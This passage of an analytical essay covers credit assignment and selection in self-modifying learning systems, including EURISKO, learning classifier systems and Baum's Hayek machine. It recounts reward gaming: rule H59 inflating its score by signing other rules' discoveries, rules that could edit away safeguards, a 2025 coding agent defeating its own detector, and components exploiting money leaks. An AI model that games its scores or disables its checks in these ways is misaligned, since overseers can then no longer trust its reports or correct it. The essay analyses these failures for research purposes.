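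Mann defends the equation as a useful definition of selection, because it describes what natural selection has in common with a shopper choosing good apples. He also extends it to traits that are categories instead of numbers, so that it describes how the whole mixture of types changes. An agent's library might lose every specialised tool while keeping the same average contribution, and a description of the mixture would show the loss.

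Two recent studies combine the equation, or the division into levels, with a model of the causes. Zandee and colleagues specified how their simulated consumers eat, fight, reproduce and imitate one another, then split the resulting selection into individual and group parts. The simulation produced the collapse under a global resource, and the split showed that selection at both levels contributed to it.

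Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, used the equation to ask when biologists may treat an insect colony as a single agent that maximises its fitness. They assumed that only the queen reproduces, so all selection is between colonies and the within-colony term is zero. They then derived six links between natural selection and optimisation. One is that if there is no scope for selection and no new variant could spread, every colony must already be behaving optimally. All six hold when the queen's genes determine the colony's characteristics. When the workers' genes wholly or partly determine them, one link holds non-trivially only if the queen and workers are related. The equation could not have yielded these conclusions without the assumptions about who reproduces and whose genes are in control.

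Van Veelen's objection therefore limits the equation's usefulness to a designer but doesn't eliminate it. As an identity, the equation can measure whether last month's pruning removed useful tools, but predicting what next month's pruning will do requires a model of how the agent scores and copies its components. Twyman and Gardner's result depends on there being no selection within the group, so it offers no reassurance about a single agent that prunes its own library, where all selection is within the group.

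## EURISKO: a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

EURISKO was a single agent that pruned its own library of rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that had begun with 115 concepts from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. The share of AM's new concepts that were any good later fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to the journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Lenat attributed this to AM's *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that determined what it tried next. He had written them for sets, and they gave poor guidance on numbers. He designed EURISKO to write new heuristics for itself, score them and drop the bad ones.

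### Units, slots and Worth

In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat describes the program's parts as *units*, records with named *slots*. One unit stood for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller. Its MyCreator slot held Lenat's name because he had typed the unit in. If a heuristic had written the unit, the slot would have held that heuristic's name.

Two other slots held numbers between 0 and 1000. Worth was the value of energy guns to a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 once simulated ships carried armour that the guns couldn't pierce. MyWorth was the unit's value to EURISKO itself. It reflected how compact the unit was, how little computer time it had wasted and how many of the changes made to it had turned out well. MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after some fruitless comparisons with other weapons. When Lenat discusses a heuristic's score, he calls it Worth.

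A heuristic was also a unit, and its slots held conditions and actions written in the programming language LISP. EURISKO took the highest-rated task from a list, collected the heuristics that might help with it, ran them and recorded the results. A task could concern a weapon, a number or another heuristic, so heuristics could rewrite and delete other heuristics.

Worth affected which rules got computer time, because EURISKO preferred rules with higher Worth, other things being equal. A log of a March 1981 run in SAILDART (1981), an archive of old Stanford computer files, contains code that sets a new conjecture's Worth partly from the Worth of the rule that proposed it. In another SAILDART log, a rule rates the tasks it proposes by averaging its own Worth with that of the concept concerned.

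Lenat gives one example in which this selection worked well. EURISKO had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, so another heuristic generalised it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version, H12′, was flagged as potentially relevant much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept the one about AND and OR and a variant of another.

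### H59

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it and at first couldn't see what made it so good. He then monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat published no figures from which to calculate a covariance, but an invented example shows how such a rule affects selection. Suppose an agent has four rules and scores each by the number of valuable conjectures that bear its name. P, Q and R make conjectures, while S makes none and adds its name to all of theirs. As with the four tools, the agent duplicates the rule with the highest score and deletes the one with the lowest.

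| Rule | Valuable conjectures it made (contribution) | Valuable conjectures with its name (score) | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The trait z is 1 for a rule that signs other rules' conjectures and 0 for one that doesn't. Its covariance with fitness is +0.25, and its mean rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Contribution has a covariance of −0.25 with fitness, and its mean falls from 1.5 to 1.25. If S had signed nothing, the agent would have deleted S and duplicated P, and mean contribution would have risen to 2.25, assuming each copy contributes as much as its original. All of these changes come from the selection term.

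In Sober's terms, there is selection for signing, because the score counts names. The rule's idleness accompanied the signing but did not add to its score, since a rule that made some of the conjectures and signed the rest would also have scored 6.

In the next round P scores 3, Q scores 2 and the two copies of S score 5 each, so the agent deletes Q and makes a third copy of S. After that, P and all three copies of S score 3 each, and the score no longer distinguishes P, the only productive rule left, from the copies of S. The number of valuable conjectures per round has fallen from 6 to 5 to 3, but the average score has gone from 3 to 3.75 and back to 3, so anyone watching only the average would have noticed nothing wrong. If the agent then breaks the tie by deleting P, there will be no new conjectures for the copies of S to sign.

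Lenat reports H59's Worth but does not say whether the program made copies or variants of the rule. The case is therefore good evidence that H59 raised its score by writing its name on other rules' discoveries, but weaker evidence that the rule spread.

Lenat also doesn't say how H59 came about, but the second log suggests one possible route. It shows the action code of a rule called H1, in which the code that adds a task to the list also includes an entry giving credit to H1. If this was the usual practice, heuristics wrote their own credit entries, and EURISKO was constantly altering the code that contained them. An alteration that kept the credit entry but removed the code that did the work would have produced something like H59.

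### Protecting the scoring code

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. If he had written a check that removed a rule's name from any discovery it had not taken part in, a heuristic could have edited the check and happened to disable it, without having any representation of the check or its purpose. The rules that signed falsely would then have regained their high Worth, and selection would have favoured them again. A coding agent of 2025 defeated its own detector through the same kind of access.

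Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This gave up part of his original design, in which even the program's control loop was a set of units so that EURISKO could improve it. He writes that EURISKO's attempts to modify its control code had always resulted in bugs.

The paper doesn't list what the meta-level contained, which matters because H59 could falsify the names that the Worth formula used without changing the formula itself. Locking the formula alone would not have stopped it. The protected code would also have had to record which rule did what, instead of accepting a rule's own entry. In Johnson's account, which differs slightly from Lenat's, H59 searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. Making the slot read-only after a unit's creation would stop that version,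 but might not stop a rule that added its name while another rule was making the conjecture.

Protecting a score from tampering also doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In its work on LISP, EURISKO had a heuristic that favoured replacing a function with one that could often do the same job using fewer resources. It found that it could replace EQUAL, which tests whether two things have the same structure, with EQ, a faster test of whether they are the same object in memory. This occasionally improved its code, but most such replacements were bugs, since two lists can have the same structure without being the same object. Because EQ is faster, an accurate, tamper-proof record of running times would still have favoured these replacements.

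Another example is Traveller, a game in which players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. EURISKO tested designs by simulating battles. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 became 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. It did this without altering the simulator. The trick helped Lenat because his goal was to win a tournament played under those rules, but the same design with the same score would have been no use to someone who wanted to learn about real warships.

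EURISKO could also infer the wrong cause from a correct score. Energy guns lost battles because armour stopped them, but EURISKO attributed the losses to their inability to fire at long range and derived a heuristic against relying on weapons that are useless at one range. Lenat considered the heuristic a good one anyway.

### The heuristic that deleted itself

Lenat describes a second bug as even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem.

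The heuristic selected rules by who had written them, giving every rule written by the program a fitness of zero, whatever it contributed. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and only 11 were valuable new heuristics. A rule that rejected everything the program wrote would have removed all 11.

Accurate scores would not have prevented this, because the heuristic called for deletion regardless of Worth. The rest survived because the heuristic applied to itself and EURISKO reached it before them. If EURISKO had reached it last, or if the heuristic had exempted itself by name, the other machine-made heuristics would have been deleted. Protected code would have had to cover deletion as well as scoring, for example by refusing to remove a rule with a good record.

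### How good the evidence is

Lenat reports both incidents as anecdotes, each in a single paragraph. He gives no listing of H59, no record of its Worth over time and no comparison run without it. Johnson's article isn't independent evidence, since it draws on Lenat's paper and on interviews with him.

Cyrano, Kenneth Haase's reimplementation of EURISKO at MIT, is the closest thing to a replication. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, says his prototype copied most of EURISKO's control structure and representation and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. He had also spent some hours with EURISKO at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. His work supports the claims that EURISKO existed and that its design could produce discoveries, but it has no bearing on H59.

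For decades nobody could check further, because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how a programmer found it in the SAILDART archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer has since run it with almost no changes, and *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for doing so. Those instructions don't mention any attempt to reproduce H59. The recovered files may not include the version in which H59 appeared, because they come from Lenat's Stanford account and he ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines.

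Lenat also took part in the selection himself. In the Traveller work he went through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". Over 1,300 hours he would have done this about a hundred times. Which heuristics survived depended on his judgement as well as on Worth, and the selection term for this work measures the two together. His rewards may also have favoured heuristics that were easy to understand. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and EURISKO 40%.

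The fleets won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while most rival fleets had about 20 large ships. Sceptics have since asked whether Lenat deserves more than 60% of the credit, and whether any program that simulated enough battles would have found the same weaknesses in the game. His paper gives them some support, because it reports that most battles were tactically trivial, so fleet design decided the result, and that a similar though less extreme fleet came second in 1981. But Lenat had never played the game before the tournament, and the game designers' own computer model had recommended about 20 huge ships. The wins show that the designs were good, but not how much Worth contributed to finding them.

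### Why the program appeared to work

Other researchers complained that Lenat's results were hard to interpret. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, said that Lenat's earlier program, AM, performed impressively but used "somewhat obscure" techniques. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. But Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, thought Lenat was unusual in the field for revisiting his program's failures at all.

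Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes much of the programs' apparent success to how they represented concepts. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of LISP, a language with deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. Lenat wrote in his own paper that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

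Heuristics had no such natural fit with LISP. Lenat first stored each one as two large blocks of code, one for conditions and one for actions, and changes to them almost always produced something useless or worse. Over six years he split the blocks into dozens of specialised slots, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of change then began to produce valuable heuristics.

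In the Price equation, this improvement belongs to the transmission term, because shorter slots made a modified heuristic less likely to be worse than its original. Lenat credits the new representation for the recovery and mentions no improvement in the scoring. EURISKO's successes are therefore poor evidence that Worth measured contribution well, since a program that often produces good modified heuristics can make discoveries even if its scores are inaccurate.

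Haase accepted the point about representation but thought it incomplete, because a discovery program must also be able to build on the concepts it has just formed. He examined how AM got from set theory to numbers. AM had replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so lists of equal length became identical. Lenat, not AM, named the resulting lists "Numbers", and Haase thought the name supplied a meaning that the program had not represented.

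## Classifier systems: rules rewarded for payoff instead of accuracy

H59 got its Worth by falsifying the record of who had discovered what. A score can also favour harmful rules when the whole record is true, as can happen in *learning classifier systems*. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who also invented the genetic algorithm, proposed them in 1976. A classifier system learns by trial and error. It keeps a stock of if-then rules, credits each rule with some of the reward that follows its use, and breeds new rules from those with the most credit.

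### Strength and the bucket brigade

A classifier system receives a string of 0s and 1s that describes the current situation. Each rule has a condition and an action. The condition is a string of the same length in which # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111.

*A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces how the scoring of these rules changed. Holland and Judith Reitman built the first working system in 1978. It stored a prediction of the reward each rule would bring, and cut that prediction sharply if the agent received less. It bred new rules from those with high predictions, so rules with erratic results left few offspring. The system learned a maze with seven locations, but it struggled to keep more than a very few different rules.

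In 1980 Holland replaced the prediction with *strength*, a balance that rises when a rule receives payment and falls when it pays others. At each step, the rules that match the situation bid for control of the agent:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, and specificity is the fraction of the condition that isn't #. The system picks a winner at random, with better odds for higher bids. The winner's bid goes to the rules that won the previous step, and any reward from outside goes to the rule that has just acted. Holland called this scheme the *bucket brigade*, after a line of people passing water to a fire. It assigns credit in tasks where the reward comes several steps after the decisions that earned it.

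Suppose rules X, Y and Z always act in that order, each bids a tenth of its strength, and a reward of 100 follows Z. All three start with a strength of 100. On the first run Y pays 10 to X, Z pays 10 to Y, and Z collects the reward and rises to 190. On the second run Z pays 19, which lifts Y to 109. On the third run Y pays 10.9, and X gains for the first time, reaching 100.9. The effect of the reward moves back one rule per run. After many runs all three approach 1,000, the strength at which a rule's bid equals the reward.

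Occasionally the genetic algorithm picks two rules, with better odds for stronger ones. It joins the first part of one to the last part of the other, changes a few characters at random, and replaces weak rules with the offspring. Strength therefore affects both which rules the agent uses now and which rules it breeds from. Bull considers the weaker emphasis on accurate prediction perhaps the most significant difference between the 1978 and 1980 designs.

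Holland's full system was hard to get working well, and interest in it waned. The computer scientist Eric Baum later blamed payment rules that failed to conserve money or protect property rights, but strength can be misleading even when the payments work as intended.

### Competing rules and competing rule sets

In Holland's design, known as the *Michigan approach*, single rules compete inside one agent, and the surviving rules determine the agent's behaviour. The main alternative is the *Pittsburgh approach*, which *Genetics-Based Machine Learning for Rule Induction* traces to S. F. Smith's 1980 doctoral thesis at the University of Pittsburgh. In this approach, the genetic algorithm works on a population of complete rule sets and scores each set as a whole.

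A Pittsburgh system selects whole sets of rules instead of individual rules, much as a breeder can select whole cages of hens instead of individual hens. It doesn't need to divide credit among rules, because it can score a set by the designer's goal.

Scoring whole rule sets, as Pittsburgh systems do, takes more testing and gives coarser information than scoring single rules. Trying 50 rule sets on 100 tasks each takes 5,000 trials per generation, whereas a Michigan agent can adjust its rules after every trial while it works. A Pittsburgh system may discard an excellent rule because the rest of its set was poor, or keep a useless one because the rest was good (hitchhiking). The Michigan approach can judge each rule separately, but it needs a score for single rules that favours good combinations, and strength often fails to do this.

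### The overgeneral rule

Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often. In situation A, going left pays 1,000. In situation B, going right pays 200. The wrong move pays nothing. The agent has one correct rule for each situation and a third rule that goes left in both. If strength settles at a rule's average payoff, and rules leave copies in proportion to strength, their shares of the population change as follows:

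| Rule | Strength | Share at start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in A | 1,000 | 33% | 59% | 78% |
| Right in B | 200 | 33% | 12% | 3% |
| Left in both | 500 | 33% | 29% | 19% |

In A, the two matching rules agree, so the choice between them doesn't matter. In B, the general rule, which goes left in both situations, has a strength of 500, while the correct rule has a strength of 200. An agent that follows the strongest matching rule therefore goes left every time and earns 500 on average, although the two correct rules together would earn 600. Breeding makes this worse, because after two rounds the general rule has more than six copies for every copy of the correct B rule.

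The selection term of the Price equation accounts for all of this. If the trait is 1 for the rule that goes right in B and 0 for the others, the first round's selection term is −0.216, the fall in that rule's share from 0.333 to 0.118. Holland's specificity factor helps the correct rule only a little. If the general rule differs from it by a single # in a ten-character condition, its bid falls by a tenth.

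Scoring rules by removal would show that the general rule does harm, since the agent earns 500 with it and 600 without it. But it would also score the correct B rule at zero, because the agent never follows that rule while the general one is present. A designer who removed both rules because of these scores would leave the agent with no rule for B.

If both correct moves pay 600, the general rule averages 300 and the correct B rule averages 600, so the general rule no longer wins. In this example, it wins only if A pays more than twice as much as B. More generally, if every correct move pays the same amount and every wrong move pays less, a rule that is sometimes wrong must average less than one that is always right.

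Tim Kovacs developed the theory of such rules. He calls a rule *overgeneral* if its action is correct in some of the situations it matches and incorrect in others. A *strong overgeneral* is also stronger than a correct rule that competes with it for control, and a *fit overgeneral* has an advantage over a correct competitor in breeding. Strong overgenerals are fit when strength determines breeding, but may not be when another score does. In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (2001), Kovacs called them the "Achilles' heel" of traditional Michigan-style systems. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004) shows that strong overgenerals depend on what he calls bias in the reward function, meaning that correct actions earn different amounts in different situations.

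A designer can sometimes remove the bias by giving every correct answer the same reward. That works for classifying letters of the alphabet, but it discards information when a mistake in A is five times as serious as one in B.

Tasks with several steps offer no such choice. *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000) argues that all but trivial tasks of this kind have biased values, even if the designer gives only one fixed reward at the end. Many learning systems *discount* a reward, counting it for less the further away it is, so that the agent prefers short routes. With a discount factor of 0.71 per step, a reward of 1,000 is worth 1,000 to the last correct move, 710 to the one before, then 504 and 358. If a wrong move earns nothing, a rule that makes the right last move but a wrong move three steps earlier averages 500, which is more than the 358 that a correct rule earns at the earlier step.

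### Collapse in a corridor

Cliff and Ross (1995) observed the problem in a running system, described in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*. ZCS is a simplified version of Holland's design that Stewart Wilson published a year earlier. Cliff and Ross used it to control a simulated animal that could see the eight cells around it and had to find food.

Cliff and Ross put the animal in a winding corridor one cell wide, with food at one end. Every cell looked different and had only one move that led closer to the food, so they expected the task to be easy. It was easy in short corridors, but in longer ones the system would learn a nearly perfect route and then suddenly lose it. In one run with 13 cells, it did worse than random wandering for about 500 trials in a row.

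They traced the collapses to two causes. Because of discounting, rules for the cell nearest the food in a 14-cell corridor received about 85 times as much reward as rules for the farthest cell, so rules for the near cells multiplied and displaced those for the far cells. Once the last rule for a distant cell was gone, the system had to create a new one with a random move, which had a one-in-eight chance of being right.

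The other cause was overgeneral rules, which kept performance low for long periods. The correct move is south in the second cell from the food and north in the seventh. The descriptions of these cells differ in only four binary digits, so a rule with four wildcards can match both. To show the effect, Cliff and Ross trained the system in a 4-cell corridor and then examined its rules in an 18-cell one. In 8 of the 14 cells it had never visited, the rules strongly favoured a wrong move.

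### XCS: breeding from accurate rules

Wilson's next system, XCS (1995), separates the two uses of strength. Each rule predicts the payoff of its action, and the agent uses these predictions to choose what to do. But a rule's chance of breeding depends only on the accuracy of its prediction, not on the size of the payoff.

Bull gives the procedure. After a reward R, the system adjusts the rule's average error ε and its prediction p by a fraction β of the difference between the old value and the new observation:

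ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(R − p)

It then converts the error into an accuracy κ. If ε is below a tolerance ε₀, κ is 1. Otherwise

κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν

where α and ν are constants that determine how steeply accuracy falls. Finally, the system divides each rule's accuracy by the total for all matching rules with the same action, and moves the rule's fitness score towards the result.

In the example with A and B, both correct rules have zero error, so their accuracy is 1. The rule that goes left in both situations predicts 500 and receives either 1,000 or 0, so it is wrong by 500 every time. If ε₀ is 10, α is 0.1 and ν is 5, its accuracy is about three in ten billion. The lower reward in B no longer puts the correct B rule at a disadvantage.

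Accuracy alone isn't enough to make the agent go right in B. If these are its only three rules, the general one supplies the only prediction for going left, and that prediction of 500 is still higher than the 200 for going right. The agent needs a fourth rule that goes left in B and accurately predicts 0. XCS averages the predictions for each action, weighted by fitness, so the fourth rule brings the prediction for left down almost to zero. While learning, XCS usually picks its actions at random on about half of its trials, which lets it learn what reward bad moves bring.

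XCS also changed breeding by choosing both parents from rules that match the current situation, a method Lashon Booker introduced in 1982. Wilson later narrowed the choice to matching rules with the same action. A rule for B therefore doesn't have to outbreed the rules for A. XCS still deletes from the whole population, but it is more likely to delete rules from large sets, which leaves room for rules that match other situations.

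### What accuracy favours

In Wilson's tests on a maze and on multiplexer problems, XCS evolved rules that were as general as they could be without losing accuracy. In the six-digit multiplexer, the first two digits give the position of one of the other four, and the right answer is the digit at that position. A rule can ignore three of the six digits and still be accurate, so it covers eight of the 64 possible inputs, and 16 such rules cover every combination of input and answer.

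General rules spread in XCS, even though the accuracy formula does not include generality, because a rule can reproduce only when it matches and a general rule matches more often. Wilson's explanation was that if two rules are equally accurate and one matches everything the other does and more, the more general rule will have more chances to reproduce and will replace the other. In the four-tool library, frequent use helped a worthless tool. XCS also favours frequently used rules, but their fitness depends on accuracy too, so a rule that gains matches by becoming unreliable loses fitness.

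Bull reports that Martin Butz and colleagues later quantified this pressure. Suppose each character in a random rule is a digit with probability s and a # otherwise. The chance that a character is a digit and matches a random input is s/2, and the chance that it matches as a # is 1 − s. The average specificity of matching rules is therefore s/(2 − s). If two thirds of the characters in the population are digits, only half of those in the matching rules are. Breeding from matching rules thus pushes the population towards generality, while selection for accuracy and random changes to the rules push it towards specificity.

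Selecting rules for accuracy favours some traits that a designer may not want. Eight of the 16 multiplexer rules always give the wrong answer. XCS keeps them because they correctly predict a payoff of zero, and they take up as much of the population as the eight useful rules. *Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems* proposes a variant called UCS for tasks where the right answer becomes known after each attempt. UCS keeps only rules for the best action, so it needs fewer of them, and Bull reports that it learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks. UCS measures a rule's accuracy as the share of its answers that are correct, then raises this share to a power to get the rule's fitness, as Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown explain in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*. With a power of 10, a rule that is right half the time gets a fitness of about 0.001. The share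 counts all mistakes equally, so a rule's fitness would not reflect that an error in A is five times as harmful as one in B.

XCS can also favour overgeneral rules. Kovacs showed how to produce them by making rewards more variable in some situations than in others. For example, suppose going left pays a steady 500 in A but either 0 or 800 in B, with equal chances, while going right in B pays a steady 425. Right is the better move in B, since left averages only 400. A rule for going left in B predicts 400 and is wrong by 400 every time. A rule for going left in both situations predicts 450. Its error is 50 in A and averages 400 in B, or 225 overall. With ν at 5, the general rule counts as almost 18 times as accurate as the specific one, so it takes over in B. Because its prediction of 450 is higher than the 425 for going right, the agent goes left and loses 25 on average. Kovacs concluded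 that a strength score is vulnerable when average payoffs differ between situations, and an accuracy score when the variability of payoffs differs.

XCS also has trouble with long tasks. Pier Luca Lanzi tested it in the 18-cell version of Cliff and Ross's corridor, where it took around 250 steps, compared with a best possible average of 9.5. It reached the optimum only after he added a procedure that made inaccurate rules more specific. Discounting shrinks all the payoffs far from the food, so a bad rule's prediction there is only slightly wrong and XCS has difficulty telling it from a good one.

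### Strength with fitness sharing

Bull and Hurst, in *ZCS Redux* (2002), argue that critics gave up on strength too early. Their case depends on *fitness sharing*, in which all the matching rules that called for the chosen action split the reward. Extra copies of a highly rewarded rule then reduce one another's share.

In the example with A and B, suppose the agent has ten copies of the rule for going left in A and two copies of the rule for going right in B. Each copy receives 100 when it acts, although A pays five times as much as B. If we add a rule for going left in both situations, it gets an eleventh of 1,000 in A and nothing in B, an average of about 45. It can't outcompete the correct rule in B, because it has to share the large payoff in A with the ten rules already there. Sharing also gives more rules to situations that pay more, which may suit an agent with room for only a few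 rules better than XCS's attempt to map everything.

Bull and Hurst tested this with a mathematical model of 400 rules and two equally common inputs. For input 0, one action paid 3,000 and the other 1,000. For input 1, the first action paid 8 and the second 1,000. An overgeneral rule that always takes the first action averages 1,504, so by strength alone it beats the correct rule for input 1. Without sharing, the whole population converged on the best-paid rule, which was for input 0. With sharing, the model kept correct rules for both inputs and the overgeneral rule died out.

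Raising the payoff of 8 to 800 made the result less reliable. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a rule's strength towards its latest income. At a rate of 0.2, or a fifth of the way, the correct rules still won, even when overgeneral and other wildcard rules made up almost the entire starting population. At a rate of 0.8, the overgeneral rule outnumbered every correct rule for input 1.

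Bull and Hurst then went back to the mazes in which ZCS had done badly. In Wilson's small maze, random movement takes 27 steps on average and the best route takes 1.7. ZCS took about 3 with Wilson's settings and about 1.9 with a learning rate of 0.8 and much heavier discounting. In the 18-cell corridor, with the same high learning rate and twice as many rules, it took about 20 steps. It reached the optimum in both mazes once they stopped the breeding and had the agent always take the action with the greatest total strength. The far cells of the corridor had fewer rules than the near cells, but the rules were about equally strong, as the theory of sharing predicts.

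These results undermine the claim that strength must produce overgeneral rules. But Cliff and Ross's version of ZCS also split rewards among rules, and it still collapsed. In the corridor, Bull and Hurst changed both the population size and the learning rate, so their runs don't show how much each change helped.

Whether it is better to reward rules for payoff or for accuracy when payoffs change depends on the kind of change. In one test, Bull and Hurst swapped the first action's payoffs between the two inputs, and the modelled ZCS took about 5,000 rounds of breeding to recover because it had almost no copies of the rules it now needed. They reason that XCS would have needed to update only two predictions, since it keeps accurate rules for bad actions as well as good ones. When the best actions stayed the same and only their payoffs changed, ZCS adapted in about 500 rounds, whereas XCS would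 have needed to break up one of its general rules.

Bull and Hurst leave open how hard ZCS is to tune in general. The high learning rate that helped in the mazes also let the overgeneral rule win in their model of the single-step task, so a designer can't rely on a setting from one task to work on another.

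## Internal markets: what selection by wealth rewards

Eric Baum thought that classifier systems failed because their rules could gain strength without helping the agent. In Holland's design, several rules could be active at once and share the reward, so a rule could gain strength just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action made things worse. EURISKO had a similar weakness, since its heuristic H59 raised its Worth by putting its name on discoveries and gave up nothing in return.

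Baum (1996) responded with a stricter market in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, proposing a program whose components buy and sell control of the agent. He named the program the Hayek machine, after Friedrich Hayek, an economist who argued that prices let people coordinate without a central planner.

### How components buy control

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in full. Each component is a short program with a sum of money, its wealth. In each auction, every component simulates running its program from the current state of the world and calculates what the resulting state would be worth. It bids that amount or its whole wealth, whichever is less. Only the highest bidder carries out its actions. As in the bucket brigade, it pays its bid to the previous winner and collects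 any reward, plus the next winner's bid.

A component with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy the starting sum, and later collects about a tenth of the copy's profit. Every component also pays a small tax on the instructions it runs. The machine deletes a component once its wealth falls below the starting sum, and returns the remainder to its creator. Wealth therefore determines which components survive and reproduce.

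Baum and Durdanovic list the winning bids for one puzzle from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a grid to let one of them out. Each component's profit, before tax and payments to its creator, follows from the bids:

| Auction | Winner | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Component 1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | +0.620 |
| 2 | Component 1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | +1.839 |
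| 3 | Component 1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | +4.533 |
| 4 | Component 1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 | +0.112 |
| 5 | Component 1198 | 13.853 | 13 (reward) | −0.853 |

The bids rise as the puzzle gets closer to a solution. The profits add up to 6.251, the reward of 13 minus the first bid of 6.749, because every payment in between goes from one component to another and cancels out. Component 1198 bid slightly too much and lost money here, but it made a profit on other puzzles.

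### Ownership and conservation of money

Baum's two rules are that everything of value must belong to some component and that money must be conserved, so whatever one component pays, another receives. The Hayek machine satisfies the first rule by auctioning the whole world to one component at a time. Sales are voluntary because an owner can keep control by outbidding everyone else, and this costs it nothing because it pays itself.

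To see why these rules should help, suppose component Y normally sells control to Z for 9, and Z then collects a reward of 10. A newcomer that does nothing useful has to bid more than 9 to get control but can resell it to Z for only 9, so it loses money. If it damages the state so that Z will pay only 6, it loses more than 3. But a newcomer that can get a reward of 12 from the same state can pay Y 10 and profit by 2, and the agent's reward rises from 10 to 12. When the other components bid accurately, a newcomer can profit only by increasing the reward the agent gets from the world. Fitness and contribution should then have a positive covariance.

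Baum developed the argument in a 1998 manifesto. The abstract, part of which appears in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), reports a result analogous to the first theorem of welfare economics. That theorem says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Baum's result assumes rational components, which accept only profitable trades. The components of a real Hayek machine start as random code, and he only conjectured that they could evolve into a working economy.

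Irrational bids can let harmful components profit. If a component Z pays for a worthless state, another component can earn money by producing that state. But Z loses money each time, so this lasts only until the machine deletes Z.

Baum and Durdanovic describe what happened when the rules were broken. When they gave new components money from outside, or when a bug in the code created money, the components learned to exploit the new source and stopped cooperating on the task. When the tax was too high, money drained out of the economy, which collapsed to essentially random components. They report these results without figures, but several different ways of creating money had the same effect, so it is unlikely that some other feature of one run was responsible.

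Their test of ownership is harder to interpret. They chose each auction's winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, as ZCS does. The machine then never solved problems of more than six blocks. They regard random selection as a violation of property rights, because bidding more no longer guarantees that an owner keeps control. But random selection also lets poor components act, and a few bad moves can ruin a long solution whatever the payment rules are.

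### Blocks World

The problems in that test came from Blocks World, the machine's main task. Each problem has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template, and the other three contain the same blocks in a different arrangement. The machine has to copy the template onto the second stack, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it has finished. It receives no reward for partial progress.

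In the best run, after about a week of training on a 450 MHz processor, the machine solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block templates in three colours. Hundreds of components acted in sequence on each problem, in roles that nobody had programmed. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the second stack, about a thousand "stackers" tried different ways of adding right ones, and "closers" declared the job finished.

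However, the components in this run could call a function that Baum and Durdanovic had written by hand, which counted how many blocks at the bottom of the second stack were already correct. Nearly all the bids were proportional to this count. Without the function, the machine evolved an approximation and solved problems with about 50 blocks. After a change to the programming language, it produced the exact function, but this version ran so slowly that after a week of training the machine could solve problems with only 20 blocks.

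These results were still much better than those of the alternatives Baum and Durdanovic tried. A neural network learned to solve only four-block problems, or eight-block problems with the hand-written count, even though they told it when it had finished. But on Rubik's cube, the machine solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30, then stopped improving. The next useful sequence of moves required a longer piece of code than random mutation was likely to produce, and credit assignment can only select code that already exists.

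Baum and Durdanovic also tried to improve how the machine wrote components, which falls under transmission in the Price equation. They added components that only created other components, and paid them from the profits of their creations. After a week, this version did 30–50% better than a control that replaced each creation with a random mutation. But the creators used so much computing time that the machine did no better than the simpler design.

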